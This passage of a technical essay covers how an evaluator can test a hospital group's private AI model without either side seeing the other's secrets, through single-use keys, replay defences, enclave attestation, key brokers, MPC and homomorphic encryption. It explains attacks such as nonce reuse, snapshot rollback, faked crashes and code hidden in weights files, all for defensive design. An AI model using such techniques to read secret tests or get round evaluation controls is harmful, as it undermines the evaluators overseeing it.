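CloudRadial, which sells software for automating IT work, documents a runner that covers part of this. The runner makes only outbound connections, and each time it checks in with the control plane it sends its identity, a timestamp, a one-time nonce and an HMAC, which is a hash computed with a secret key. The control plane recomputes the HMAC with the same key and rejects the request if the two don't match. The runner doesn't use encrypted tests or keys for individual runs, so it corresponds to steps 1, 3 and 4.

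CloudRadial's design also shows why the runner in the protocol uses a public-key signature. The company stores only a one-way hash of the runner's secret, so nobody can read the secret from its servers. But it uses that hash to verify the runner's codes, so the runner must be computing them from the same hash, and someone who copied CloudRadial's database could presumably forge check-ins. With signatures, the evaluator's database would contain only public keys, which can't be used to forge check-ins.

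In its general guidance on key management, NIST also recommends using each key for only one purpose. The protocol follows this advice by using the permanent key only for signing and the temporary one only for decryption.

### Binding each question to its place

The cipher that encrypts the questions should also detect changes. Authenticated encryption adds a short tag to each message, and decryption fails if anyone has altered the message. The tag can also cover associated data, which is sent unencrypted but can't be changed without detection. For each question, the associated data might be the run number, the hospital group's name and the question's position in the test. This would prevent an administrator from swapping question 30 for an easier one from an earlier run.

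*GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate graphical interfaces, lists what to keep fixed in each private evaluation, including the sampling settings and the versions of the dataset, code, prompts and marking model. The evaluator could put a hash of these in the associated data, so that the file can be decrypted only for a run with the agreed versions and settings.

The evaluator could go further and encrypt every question under its own key. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a program for a reverse-engineering benchmark whose pages (small blocks of code) each have a separate key. The associated data includes the page's position and length. An analyst who stops the program at the moment of decryption recovers only one page. Similarly, if the key service released 400 question keys one at a time, a single copy of the runner's memory would reveal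 one question, and the evaluator could stop the test if something looked wrong. An administrator who recorded the memory throughout would still get all 400 questions.

Encryption leaves the length of each message visible, so before the run started, someone at the hospital could see which questions were long. Barnes and colleagues suggest padding the messages where that matters.

### When the cipher's own nonce repeats

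The cipher also needs its own nonce, separate from the one in the runner's request. AES-GCM, a widely used form of authenticated encryption, uses a key and a 96-bit nonce to produce a stream of pseudorandom bits, which it combines with the message. If the sender uses the same key and nonce for two messages, the stream is the same for both. An attacker can then combine the two encrypted messages to cancel out the stream, leaving a mixture of the two plaintexts from which the attacker can often recover both. The attacker may also be able to forge messages.

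Suppose the evaluator has a bank of 10,000 prompts and encrypts each one separately under one data key, with a random nonce each time. For n nonces there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair has a chance of 1 in 2⁹⁶ of being identical. The chance of at least one collision is therefore about

n(n − 1)/2 ÷ 2⁹⁶ = 49,995,000 ÷ (7.9 × 10²⁸) ≈ 6 × 10⁻²².

The risk of a random nonce repeating by chance is negligible. NIST allows up to 2³² messages (about 4.3 billion) under one AES-GCM key with random nonces, and even at that limit the chance of a collision is only about 1 in 8.6 billion. The danger is that a faulty random number generator, or a program that resets its counter to zero after a restart, will repeat a nonce.

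An attacker can also cause a repeat deliberately. Suppose the hospital group wants to encrypt the result on its way back. The wrapping method lets both sides derive further keys from the same shared secret, so the runner might derive one for the result. Barnes and colleagues explain that an attacker can record the service's reply and send it to the runner again. The runner then derives the same key and nonce and encrypts a second result, which differs from the first if only in its timestamp, so the attacker has two different messages encrypted under one key and nonce.

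An example in the 2022 specification had this weakness. The new draft fixes it by mixing a fresh random value into every response. A runner that had already erased its temporary private key would also be safe, because it could no longer open the repeated reply.

### Remembering which requests have come before

The key service has to store the nonce of each request it accepts, but if requests also carry a timestamp, it can delete the nonce once the request is too old to be accepted again. For example, if the service accepts timestamps up to five minutes before or after its own clock, it never has to keep a nonce for more than ten minutes.

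The hospital group would make one request per run. A large evaluator with many customers and a separate key for every question might receive 200 requests a second. It would then store at most 10 × 60 × 200 = 120,000 nonces, which take up about 1.9 MB at 16 bytes each. A database might need several times that, which is still a small amount of storage.

Keeping the list consistent is harder. TLS 1.3 has the same problem, because it lets a returning visitor send data in the first message, before the two sides have exchanged anything fresh. An eavesdropper can record that message and send it again. *TLS 1.3 0-RTT and Anti-Replay*, an online explanation of the standard, describes two defences. The server can accept each session ticket only once and keep a database of the valid ones, or it can record recent opening messages and reject duplicates. The minimum guarantee is that each server instance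 accepts a message at most once.

That minimum is too weak for a test. If the evaluator had three servers with separate lists, the same request could succeed three times. The servers need a shared list, and each must check and record a nonce in a single operation. Otherwise, two copies of a request that arrive at the same moment will both pass. A service that keeps the list only in memory loses it when it restarts, and should then refuse all requests for ten minutes. If someone sets the service's clock back by an hour, requests from an hour ago become valid again, but their nonces are no longer on the list.

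The service can avoid the clock problem by issuing the nonce itself, though this adds a message before each request. It is even simpler for an evaluator with a few hundred runs a year to keep every run number and nonce permanently.

### Four ways to manage the keys

Instead of issuing a key online for each run, the evaluator could give all its customers the same long-lived key, give each customer its own key, or load a batch of single-use keys onto the runner in advance.

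| Design | What a thief of the key can read | How the evaluator revokes it | After a crash | Retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long-lived key for everyone | Any customer's test file, old or new | Re-encrypts every file and sends every customer a new key | The runner restarts at once | Unlimited, and invisible to the evaluator |
| One key per customer | Any of that customer's files, until the key changes | Replaces that customer's key | The runner restarts at once | Unlimited, and invisible to the evaluator |
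| Online key per run | One run's questions | Refuses the next request | The runner asks the service again | The evaluator allows or refuses each one |
| Preloaded offline keys | Every run whose key is still on the machine | Has somebody remove the keys by hand | The runner retries with the same key or uses up another | Limited only by records on the owner's machine |

The long-lived designs are convenient and suit tests that are not very secret. For the dosing questions, the online key is clearly better because a theft affects only one run and the evaluator sees every attempt, but the hospital group can't start a test while the service is down.

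An online key doesn't need a network connection. If the runner is on a machine with no outside connection, the IT department can carry the signed request out on a drive and bring the wrapped key back the same way. Ten minutes would be too short for this, so the service should issue the nonce and allow a few days for the reply.

Revocation has no effect on a data key that is already on the owner's machine. CloudRadial's runners have the same limitation because they can't receive inbound connections. When a customer revokes a runner, the runner receives the revocation at its next check-in, records that it has retired, and stops. A runner with preloaded keys might not check in for a year.

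A strict single-use rule causes problems when a run crashes. If the runner fails on question 212, the service will receive a second request for a run that has already started. If it refuses, the evaluator has exposed 212 questions and has no score. If it agrees, a hospital group that dislikes the answers so far can stop the run and report a crash. Cruz and Aji recommend setting a retry policy beforehand, such as allowing one retry, and only after a temporary infrastructure failure. The runner could also send the service a hash of each answer as it goes, adding random text before hashing so that nobody can guess a one-word answer from its hash. The first 211 answers would then still count after a restart.

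If the connection drops after the service records the nonce and sends the wrapped key, but before the reply arrives, the runner will send the same request again. The service will reject it as a replay, so an honest customer can't take the test. The service can avoid this by saving its reply and resending it when it receives an identical request. This is safe because only the original temporary private key can open the reply. The service can handle results the same way, sending a second receipt for an identical copy and refusing a different result.

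### How a restored snapshot revives a used key

Preloaded keys have another weakness, which comes from virtual machine snapshots. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and a snapshot is a file that stores its entire state. An administrator can restore the machine from it later, and IT departments often take one before a risky update.

Suppose the evaluator has loaded twelve keys for a year of monthly tests. In March the administrator takes a snapshot. The runner then uses the third key, marks it as used and erases it. If the administrator restores the snapshot, the third key comes back, along with a list that shows it as unused. The runner can't detect the change, because everything it could check was part of the snapshot. Encrypting or signing the list wouldn't help, since the old list is genuine. An honest administrator who restores a backup after a disk failure would cause the same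 problem.

A machine restored from a snapshot may also repeat random numbers if its generator continues from the saved state. Barnes and colleagues warn that bad randomness can make a sender repeat a shared secret, and so reuse the same key and nonce. The evaluator's servers do most of the encrypting, so the evaluator should be careful with its snapshots too.

The record of used keys has to be kept outside the snapshot. One possibility is a ledger, run by the evaluator or a third party, that marks each key as used before the runner may open the file. But if the whole key is already on the machine, an administrator can ignore the ledger. The ledger must therefore hold back something the runner needs, such as half of the key, and release it only once. The runner then has to contact the ledger for every test, so the design no longer works offline.

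A hardware counter works without a connection. Some security chips have a counter that only goes up, and can release a key only when the counter has a particular value. The chip would release the third key only while the counter was at two, and the runner would raise it to three before decrypting anything. Restoring the snapshot would bring back the old list, but the counter would stay at three and the chip would not release the key again. If the runner crashed just after raising the counter, the evaluator would therefore have to supply a spare key. Raising the counter at the end of the test would avoid this, but an administrator could then cut the power on the last question and start again.

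The counter has to be in a physical chip because many virtual machines have a simulated security chip, and a snapshot may include its counter.

### The host can still copy the questions

None of this stops the hospital group's administrators from reading the questions during the test. They don't have to tamper with the runner, because the program that serves the model belongs to the hospital group and may well log every prompt by default. An administrator could also copy the data key from the runner's memory and use it to decrypt the file at any later time, because "single-use" means only that the service won't issue the key again.

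The scheme still gives useful protection against everyone else. Nobody at the hospital group can study the questions before the run, and a thief who finds the encrypted file in a backup can't read it. The evaluator also has a record of which organisation opened which questions and when, which would narrow the list of suspects if any questions turned up in public. These are probably the most important protections against an honest but careless owner, as long as the model's own logs are switched off.

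Once a key has been used, the evaluator can encrypt the same 400 questions under a new one for the next hospital, but the first hospital may still have copies, so the evaluator also needs a contract. *GUIGuard-Bench* requires one for its private test set, under which the operator of the model's API must agree not to train on the data, inspect it by hand or keep it beyond temporary logs. If the operator can't give an adequate guarantee, the evaluation should not go ahead.

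An enclave could hide the questions from the administrators too, and the protocol would hardly change. Biderman and colleagues' chat prototype decrypts the prompts and runs the model inside an enclave.

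## Releasing keys only to hardware that proves what it is running

Single-use keys let the evaluator decide when the hospital group's server gets the questions, but an administrator can still read the questions once the runner decrypts them. An enclave can prevent that. Suppose the two sides rent one from a cloud company. The hospital group sends its weights there, the evaluator sends its questions, and neither wants the other side or the cloud company to see what it sent.

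If both sides simply trusted the cloud company, as hospitals that store patients' records with one already do, their secrets would be readable in the memory of one machine during the test. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and Pattern Labs (a security company now called Irregular), therefore assumes that an attacker controls every machine, network and storage system outside the enclave. The attacker might be a dishonest employee or an intruder with an employee's password, and neither customer could tell from outside. The paper also assumes that any party might try to steal from the others.

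The argument is stronger when the host operator is one of the parties, as Google was in the Gemini pilot. With an enclave, both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the software inside the enclave, but no longer the host's staff. The manufacturer probably has no interest in 400 questions about doses. The software needs more care, because one of the two sides may have written it.

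### How a chip proves what it is running

On current server processors, an enclave is usually a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the enclave's data before writing it to memory and decrypts it when reading it back, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data. The processor also disables debugging tools such as breakpoints, which would let an administrator pause the program and inspect it. Developers can start an enclave in a debug mode that re-enables these tools, so nobody should release a real key to an enclave in that mode.

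From a distance, the evaluator can't distinguish an enclave from an ordinary server with software that imitates one. The evidence comes from a measured start-up, in which the machine hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the hash to a running total. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the firmware, the operating system and the test program in the order they load, a typical scheme starts with M₀ = 0 and computes

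Mᵢ = H(Mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(cᵢ)),

where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. The final value is the measurement. Software can add to the total but can't reset it, so a malicious program that loads third can't remove its own hash. Changing one byte of the operating system produces a different measurement, and so does loading the same pieces in a different order.

The processor puts the measurement in a report, together with its firmware version and whether debugging is on, and signs the report with a private key that should never leave the chip. The manufacturer has certified the matching public key, so anyone can check that a genuine AMD or Intel chip produced the report. Key release depends on a 64-byte field in the report that the program inside the enclave can fill with anything.

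Most large models run on GPUs, which are separate chips with their own memory, so protecting the processor alone isn't enough. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two solutions. The first uses a GPU with its own enclave features. The processor can pass encrypted data straight to the GPU, or the processor's enclave can decrypt the data and re-encrypt it for the trip between the chips. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open design for private use of cloud models, explains that NVIDIA's H100 uses the re-encryption method. The second solution is for GPUs without enclave features. The hardware can reserve the GPU for one enclave, but the data then travels between the chips unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is "not airtight".

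A GPU with enclave features signs its own report. Intel recommends checking that report together with the processor's, because the GPU relies on the processor's enclave to manage the data it receives. Even if the GPU's report is good, the program sending it the questions could be running outside the processor's enclave, where the questions can be read.

Models that need several GPUs are harder to protect. According to NVIDIA's release notes, one multi-GPU mode on the H100's generation of chips leaves traffic between the GPUs unencrypted. The company advertises encrypted links on its newer Blackwell chips.

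### From encrypted weights to a wrapped key

The hospital group encrypts its weights with a data key and uploads the file to the cloud company's storage. The encrypted file still needs some protection, because a thief could keep a copy for years in case the key leaks or somebody breaks the cipher.

The cloud company then starts the enclave with the agreed program, which contains no secrets. The program contacts a key broker, a service that checks attestation and releases a key only if the stated conditions are met. It asks for a challenge, and the broker replies with a nonce, n. The program creates a temporary key pair, keeps the private key in the enclave's memory, and puts a hash of the nonce and the public key, pk, in the report's free field. The processor signs the result:

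R = Sign(M, settings, H(n ‖ pk)).

One signature now covers the challenge, the software and the temporary key. The program sends R and pk to the broker, with the GPU's report if there is one. The broker checks that:

- a chain of certificates links the signature to the chip's manufacturer, and the manufacturer has revoked none of them
- the firmware is recent enough and debugging is off
- H(n ‖ pk) matches a nonce that the broker issued recently and has not accepted before
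- the measurement M is on the approved list
- the GPU's report passes similar checks and its confidential mode is on.

If any check fails, the broker does not release the data key. Otherwise, it encrypts the data key with pk so that only this enclave can recover it. The program then decrypts the weights in protected memory.

An administrator could fake the software hash in the single-use scheme but can't fake M. If they add a line to the program to copy the questions to disk, M changes before the program starts, and the broker won't release the key because the new value isn't on its list.

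Replaying last week's report fails too, because it contains last week's nonce. Even if the broker accepted it, the attacker couldn't decrypt the data key, because the private key needed to do so disappeared when last week's enclave stopped. An attacker might instead run a fake enclave, pass the broker's challenge to a genuine one and forward the genuine enclave's report. This report is fresh, but the broker encrypts the data key for the genuine enclave, so the attacker can't decrypt it. If the attacker substitutes another public key, it won't match the hash in the report.

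NVIDIA's reference design, last updated in June 2026, applies these steps to proprietary models on customers' own machines. Its *Introduction* explains that developers now mostly protect their weights by selling access through an API, while customers with sensitive data want to run the model on machines they control. In the design, the developer sends the customer an encrypted model. According to the *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the developer also loads the decryption key and the release conditions into a key service at the customer's site, and the service releases the key after attestation.

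NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* describes how to test this design. The operator first obtains a harmless sample key with the approved setup. The operator then tries an altered program, a different number of virtual processors, a GPU outside its confidential mode and expired certificates, and the system must refuse a key each time. The evaluator and the hospital group could run these tests together in an afternoon before either sends anything valuable.

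### Two owners and one enclave

The same exchange works for the evaluator's questions. The evaluator runs a second broker that holds the data key for the questions, and the program inside the enclave contacts both brokers. Each broker issues its own nonce and checks the report against its own list. If the hospital group approves the program and the evaluator does not, the weights load but the questions never arrive, so the test can't start.

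Without a broker, the evaluator's own computer can challenge the enclave, check the report and encrypt the questions directly with the temporary public key. The evaluator must avoid a TLS connection that ends at the cloud company's server instead of inside the enclave because, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out, this shares the data with the host.

For the program that handles both sides' secrets, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loader, which receives encrypted weights and inputs, runs the model and does nothing else. The loader should contain no secrets of its own because anyone can read its code. Evaluators could examine it carefully once and then use it, with the same approved measurement, at every hospital.

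Developers of frontier models often want to hide a model's architecture as well as its weights. The paper proposes sending the architecture as encrypted data that the loader reads. This is safe for the evaluator only if the loader treats the data as a description of mathematical operations. Files in some common weight formats can run arbitrary code when opened. The hospital group could use such a format to hide instructions in its weights file that copy the questions out, and the measurement would still be correct because it covers only the loader. The evaluator should therefore insist on a format that holds only numbers and a loader that rejects everything else. Pattern Labs and Anthropic similarly warn that a bug in the code that reads weights or inputs could let an attacker take over the enclave.

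The hospital group might prefer to run the enclave in its own data centre. It would then have little need to hide the weights from the host, and only the evaluator would need a broker. But the evaluator would have to rely on a chip that the hospital group could physically open, which makes the hardware harder to secure.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a three-way problem of trust, one part of which is that the company running the machines can't be sure a customer's program is harmless. An enclave makes this harder to check because administrators can no longer look inside it. They still control its network connections, so the hospital's IT department should restrict those as strictly as it would for an ordinary runner.

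### A common format for release conditions

OPAQUE, a company that runs AI systems inside enclaves, has proposed a standard way to specify the conditions for releasing a model's key. Its Weight Custody Manifest, released as a developer preview in September 2026, is a file that identifies the weights and lists the software measurements and hardware evidence a broker must receive before releasing the key. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the broker, both sign the file.

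*Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an Agentic AI Foundation article by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, explains that the signatures aren't enough by themselves because the broker also has to know in advance which manifest applies. Otherwise an attacker could write a lenient manifest, sign it with new keys and present it with the request.

OPAQUE also published 91 conformance checks, which developers can run on the software. Help Net Security lists 32 at the first level, 37 at the second, 12 at the third and 10 at the fourth. The checks cover the manifest's signatures, the decision to release a key, the handling of the key afterwards and the record of which models derive from which. All 91 pass, but the checks on processor reports use made-up root certificates instead of a manufacturer's, and the suite doesn't verify GPU signatures.

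The public demonstration is further from real hardware. The broker and the workload run in a single ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. Siddique reports that the broker released the key for an approved measurement, then refused to release it for an unlisted one, with an explanation that the measurement was not on the accepted list.

The checks are therefore decent evidence that the software makes the right decisions when it receives the right inputs, but they can't establish whether a real chip would protect the weights. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies. Those runs are more relevant, but a hospital would have to repeat them on the machine it planned to use. Siddique describes the 91 checks as a self-test, not an independent certification.

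### Who should run the broker

Whoever controls a broker can usually get the keys it holds, so a bad choice of broker can undo the enclave's protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare the first three arrangements below for a model's weights. NVIDIA's design uses the fourth, and the Weight Custody Manifest allows the fifth.

| Where the broker runs | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
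| In the secret owner's account at the cloud company that hosts the enclave | Easiest to set up, since the cloud's key service may check enclave reports itself | The cloud company can reach the keys, and a thief with an administrator's password can rewrite the conditions |
| On the secret owner's own machine | The host has no access | The owner has to protect the keys and write correct checks, which are difficult engineering tasks |
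| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves protected memory | The key is hard to keep through a restart |
| At the site where the model runs | Works inside a closed network | The site's administrators may be able to change the conditions |
| With an independent custodian | Neither side controls it | Both sides have to trust the custodian |

The first weakness is easy to exploit. Somebody who takes over an administrator's account can find the encrypted weights in storage, add themselves to the key service's rules and decrypt the file without attacking the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that a model owner loses its assurance whenever another party controls the key service and only software rules restrict that service.

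The same reasoning applies to the questions, so the evaluator should run its own broker for them. NVIDIA's arrangement would be a mistake here if the hospital's IT department administered the key service, because an administrator could release the questions to any program. An evaluator too small to run a secure broker might use a custodian that isn't paid by the hospital group.

For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a report from RAND, an American research institute, that calls for the third arrangement, with the key created and stored inside the enclave. They also suggest keeping a broker offline except when it is needed. This is inconvenient for a chatbot that may restart at any time, but practical for a test that takes one afternoon a year.

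### Direct checks and cached tokens

The broker can check the chip's report itself or rely on a token from someone else who has checked it. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, uses both methods in an encrypted version of its rented model service. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the choice depends on the processor.

With AMD processors, Cohere uses the background-check model, in which the customer's software sends the enclave a fresh nonce and checks the processor's report. The customer's software sends the GPU's evidence to an NVIDIA service, so the customer still relies on one outside verifier. With Intel processors, Cohere uses the passport model, in which an Intel service challenges the enclave, checks the report and issues a signed token that is valid for a few minutes. The customer's software then checks that Intel signed the token and that the token covers the enclave's public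 key.

A token saves work when many people use the same enclave. *OpenPcc* keeps signed tokens on a gateway, a server that routes requests, so that the system doesn't have to collect and verify new evidence for every prompt. The gateway needs no protection of its own because it handles only encrypted data.

However, a token can be out of date. If a manufacturer revokes a chip's certificate one minute after Intel's service issues a five-minute token, customers may keep trusting that chip for another four minutes. The token is also tied to Intel's challenge rather than the customer's, so an attacker can replay it while it is valid. This gains the attacker little, because the customer still encrypts data for the genuine enclave.

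The evaluator needs only one key release per run, so caching would save it almost nothing. A direct check is the better choice if the evaluator has the skill to maintain it. The broker needs up-to-date certificates and revocation lists from each manufacturer, and a bug in the broker's signature check could let a fake enclave pass.

### Renewing and withdrawing access

With single-use keys, the evaluator couldn't revoke a data key that was already on the owner's machine. An enclave helps if the approved program is written to stop when its permission ends. The Weight Custody Manifest requires the program to renew its permission at a set interval, and to stop serving the model and wipe the key if it can't. If the interval is ten minutes, the program can keep running for at most ten minutes after its permission is revoked.

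That limit depends on the program having a reliable clock, since a host that could slow the clock could stretch the ten minutes. Wiping the key is also harder than marking it as gone. Siddique warns that changing a state in the Python software doesn't prove that the key is gone from a real machine's memory. Renewal also gives a test another way to fail. If the evaluator's broker went down for fifteen minutes, the hospital group's run would stop even though nobody had done anything wrong.

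Old versions of the program are also a risk. Suppose researchers find a flaw in last year's loader and the evaluator approves a repaired one. The hospital group can still start the old loader in a genuine enclave, obtain a genuine report and use the flaw to read the questions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The defence is to remove the old measurement from the broker's list as soon as the flaw is known. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* recommends preserving earlier values when software changes, so that an operator can undo a bad update. That is sensible as long as the broker doesn't accept them in the meantime.

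Both sides must approve every security update before the next test, because each update changes the measurement. This also applies in emergencies. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* allows an administrator to restart or replace a broken enclave at any time, but if the repair changes a measured component, the broker releases no keys until somebody has reviewed and registered the new measurement.

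### From source code to measurement

A measurement is only a long number, so to approve one, the evaluator has to know which program it belongs to and what that program does.

The first problem is that attestation measures the finished program, not the source code that people read. Suppose the hospital group shows the evaluator clean source code, adds a hidden function while building the program, and reports the resulting measurement as the expected one. Attestation would then correctly confirm that the enclave was running the altered program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that if one side controls the build, the others have no assurance, even if they have all read the source code.

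A reproducible build solves this. Normally, building the same source twice gives slightly different files, because the tools insert details such as the date or a folder name. Developers can remove these differences so that the same source always gives the same file. The hospital group builds and publishes the program, and the evaluator builds it separately and checks that the two match byte for byte. The comparison has to cover every step, from compiling the code to packaging it with an operating system as an enclave image, since someone could add the hidden function at any of them.

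If a reproducible build isn't possible, the evaluator can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with the source, but this takes skill and may miss something. Both sides can instead use a program that a third party wrote and built, if they trust the third party's assurances.

Complete reproducibility still seems to be rare. *OpenPcc* compares six earlier designs for running models privately and finds none that would let an outsider rebuild the whole running system and match its measurement. Apple, for instance, publishes the software images for its private cloud service but only part of the source code and build process. Cohere's documentation describes its code as open source and reproducibly built, but *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reported in September that the company was still planning to publish the full serving software. OPAQUE reports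 that two independent builds of its development kit gave identical output across 5,948 files.

If both sides download the same compromised compiler, their programs will match perfectly but contain the same hidden function. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 demonstration in which the standard tools for building enclaves came over an unencrypted web connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

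The second problem is that approved code can still leak data. Siddique gives the example of an application with an approved function for exporting data. Attestation confirms that the function is present but doesn't stop it from exporting data. The runner might also write the current question to a crash report, or an old library might contain a flaw that lets an attacker take over the program with a specially written prompt. The measurement would be correct in both cases. It also describes the software as it was at start-up, so it wouldn't necessarily reveal an attacker who broke in an hour later.

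Models also leave traces in memory. While a model answers, it stores intermediate results for the text so far in a KV cache, and *OpenPcc* cites research showing that these are enough to reconstruct the prompt. The program should wipe them after each question. Someone has to check the code for all of this, which is easier if the program is small. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty image and adding only the libraries the program needs.

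### What NVIDIA's threat model leaves out

A threat model lists the attacks that a design should withstand. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* covers an administrator who tries to read the enclave's memory, a thief who copies weights from a disk, and people who attach ordinary debugging tools. It also names what the design doesn't protect against:

- **A malicious program from the model provider.** In NVIDIA's design, the provider supplies the software that runs inside the enclave.
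- **Flaws in that software.** A bug in the code that runs the model can expose whatever the enclave holds.
- **Logging by the application.** If the program writes prompts to a log outside the enclave, encrypted memory doesn't help.
- **A compromised administrator of the attestation or key service.** This person could approve a bad measurement or release a key directly.
- **Side channels.** An attacker may learn secrets indirectly, for instance from the timing of memory accesses.
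- **Physical attack.** Someone with the machine in front of them can attach equipment to it.
- **Denial of service.** The operator can switch the machine off, block its network or refuse to start the enclave.

The first exclusion matters most to an evaluator. NVIDIA wrote the design for companies that buy a model to use on their own data, and these customers can limit what the software sends out of their networks. In a test, the model provider might want to read the questions, and here it would also write the program that decrypts them. If the provider also runs the network, as the hospital group would in its own data centre, the evaluator can't rely on a firewall to stop the questions from leaving.

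NVIDIA argues that the parties don't usually need unrestricted access to each other's source code, because they can agree on signed files, measured builds and permitted network paths. It accepts that some high-assurance deployments may need a source review or a reproducible build. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say everyone with a secret in the enclave should be able to inspect the source. They are right for a double-blind evaluation, because a signature from the hospital group would show the evaluator only that the group had approved its own program.

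Denial of service reveals nothing, but a hospital group that runs the enclave itself could still fake a crash. The evaluator therefore needs a retry rule here too, and its broker has to count each release of the key.

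## Testing on encrypted data without trusting any hardware

With an enclave, the evaluator and the hospital group both have to trust a chip manufacturer whose designs they can't inspect. Anyone who extracted the signing key from one chip could forge its reports, possibly without either side noticing. Cryptographic methods replace this trust with the assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. Researchers openly try to disprove that assumption. The evaluator can run its half of the calculation on its own computer, with software it has checked. The other half could run in the hospital group's data centre, because the administrators there would learn nothing useful by opening the machine.

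### Calculating with shares of a secret

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets two parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing each other their own. MPC can work for a language model because text reaches the model as lists of numbers, which the model mostly multiplies by its weights and adds together.

Suppose the evaluator has the number 37, the hospital group has 25, and they want the sum. They keep only the last two digits of every result. The evaluator picks 82 at random, keeps it, and sends the hospital group 55, because 82 + 55 = 137, which ends in 37. The hospital group similarly splits 25 into 64, which it keeps, and 61, which it sends. The evaluator adds 82 and 61 to get 43, and the hospital group adds 55 and 64 to get 19. They reveal these totals, and 43 + 19 = 62, the correct sum.

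The hospital group learns nothing from the 55, because any number from 0 to 99 was equally likely to produce it. But the evaluator can subtract its own 37 from 62 to get the 25. MPC doesn't hide what can be worked out from the result, so the two sides should reveal as little as possible, perhaps only the final score.

Multiplication takes more work. Suppose the parties hold shares of a weight, 6, and of a number from the prompt, 7. Beforehand, they obtain shares of two random numbers that neither of them knows, say a = 3 and b = 5, and of their product, c = 15. They reveal 6 − a = 3 and 7 − b = 2, which is safe because a and b are random. Then

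6 × 7 = (a + 3)(b + 2) = c + 2a + 3b + 6 = 15 + 6 + 15 + 6 = 42.

Each party can calculate its share of this alone, since it only multiplies its shares of a, b and c by public numbers. However, every multiplication uses up fresh random numbers and requires the parties to exchange messages, and a large model performs billions of multiplications for each token (a word or part of a word).

MPC hides the questions from the hospital group and the weights from the evaluator. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) explains that both sides still have to know the model's architecture, and that the most efficient systems assume "semi-honest" parties, who follow the protocol but may study everything they receive. Stricter protocols can detect cheating during the calculation, but they don't stop the hospital group from entering another model's weights at the start. If a third party supplies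 the random numbers, it must not reveal either side's numbers to the other.

### What TRUCE measured in 2024

TRUCE, a benchmarking platform from Microsoft Research India, supports five arrangements: a trusted model owner's API, an open model run by a trusted dataset owner, a trusted third party, an enclave and MPC.

Rajore and colleagues timed the last three on cloud machines with one H100 GPU each. For MPC, they connected two machines with a 24-gigabit link. The times below are averages over ten inputs, with 100 tokens in each text input. The last column shows each test's total traffic divided by its number of items.

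| Model and test | Third party | Enclave | MPC | MPC traffic per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, judging the sentiment of film reviews | 0.00137 s | 0.00161 s | 1.322 s | 0.8 GB |
| Airavata, deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 0.00832 s | 0.00845 s | 12.157 s | 15.1 GB |
| Llama2-7B, predicting the last word of a passage | 0.05298 s | 0.05354 s | 12.269 s | 38.6 GB |
| VGG16, recognising objects in photographs | 0.00055 s | 0.00058 s | 0.329 s | 0.3 GB |

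For Llama2-7B, the enclave added about 1% to the running time, while MPC took about 230 times as long. Running MPC on all 5,153 passages would take nearly 18 hours and generate about 199,000 GB of traffic. The network was probably the bottleneck, since sending 38.6 GB per passage in 12 seconds fills a 24-gigabit link. If the hospital group's model were the same size, 400 questions of this length would generate about 15,400 GB of traffic, which would take 34 hours to send over a one-gigabit connection.

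MPC has since become faster. *FuseFSS* (2026) compares a new method with Sigma, the MPC software that Rajore and colleagues used. The new method cut the time for 128 tokens on BERT-large, a text-analysis model, from 4.0 to 3.0 seconds, but each run used up about 37 GB of keys generated beforehand. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a protocol that lets a user run a 70-billion-parameter model while storing 179 MB locally instead of 140 GB. The protocol is for open-weight models, so it wouldn't suit the hospital group's private one.

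### Asking encrypted questions

Homomorphic encryption needs much less communication. The evaluator encrypts a question and keeps the secret key. The hospital group's server calculates directly on the encrypted numbers. For example, multiplying an encrypted 7 by 6 gives an encrypted 42. The evaluator then decrypts the result. The server never has the question or the answer in readable form, and the weights can stay on it unencrypted.

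The server can only add, multiply and rearrange the encrypted numbers, so it has to approximate the model's other functions with polynomials. Each multiplication brings the encrypted data closer to a limit, after which the server must refresh it in a slow step called bootstrapping.

*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) processed a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B in 366.4 seconds on one H100. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took 94.5 seconds for the same length on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. At 25.3 seconds each, 400 short questions would take 2.8 hours, so an encrypted multiple-choice test of a small language model is already feasible. However, 128 tokens is only about 90 words, too few for a question with a long patient history.

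Combining homomorphic encryption with MPC doesn't necessarily help. *EncFormer* (2026) uses both and runs roughly 30,000 times slower than ordinary inference. At that rate, a 4-millisecond run of the small model GPT-2 would take about two minutes.

Fan and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol, and they don't try to protect its weights. In their design, the user's computer converts the tokens into the model's internal numbers, so the evaluator would need a copy of the conversion table, which is part of the weights. The evaluator also can't tell which model answered. The hospital group could run a better model on the encrypted questions, and the decrypted answers would look normal.

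### Proving which weights gave the answer

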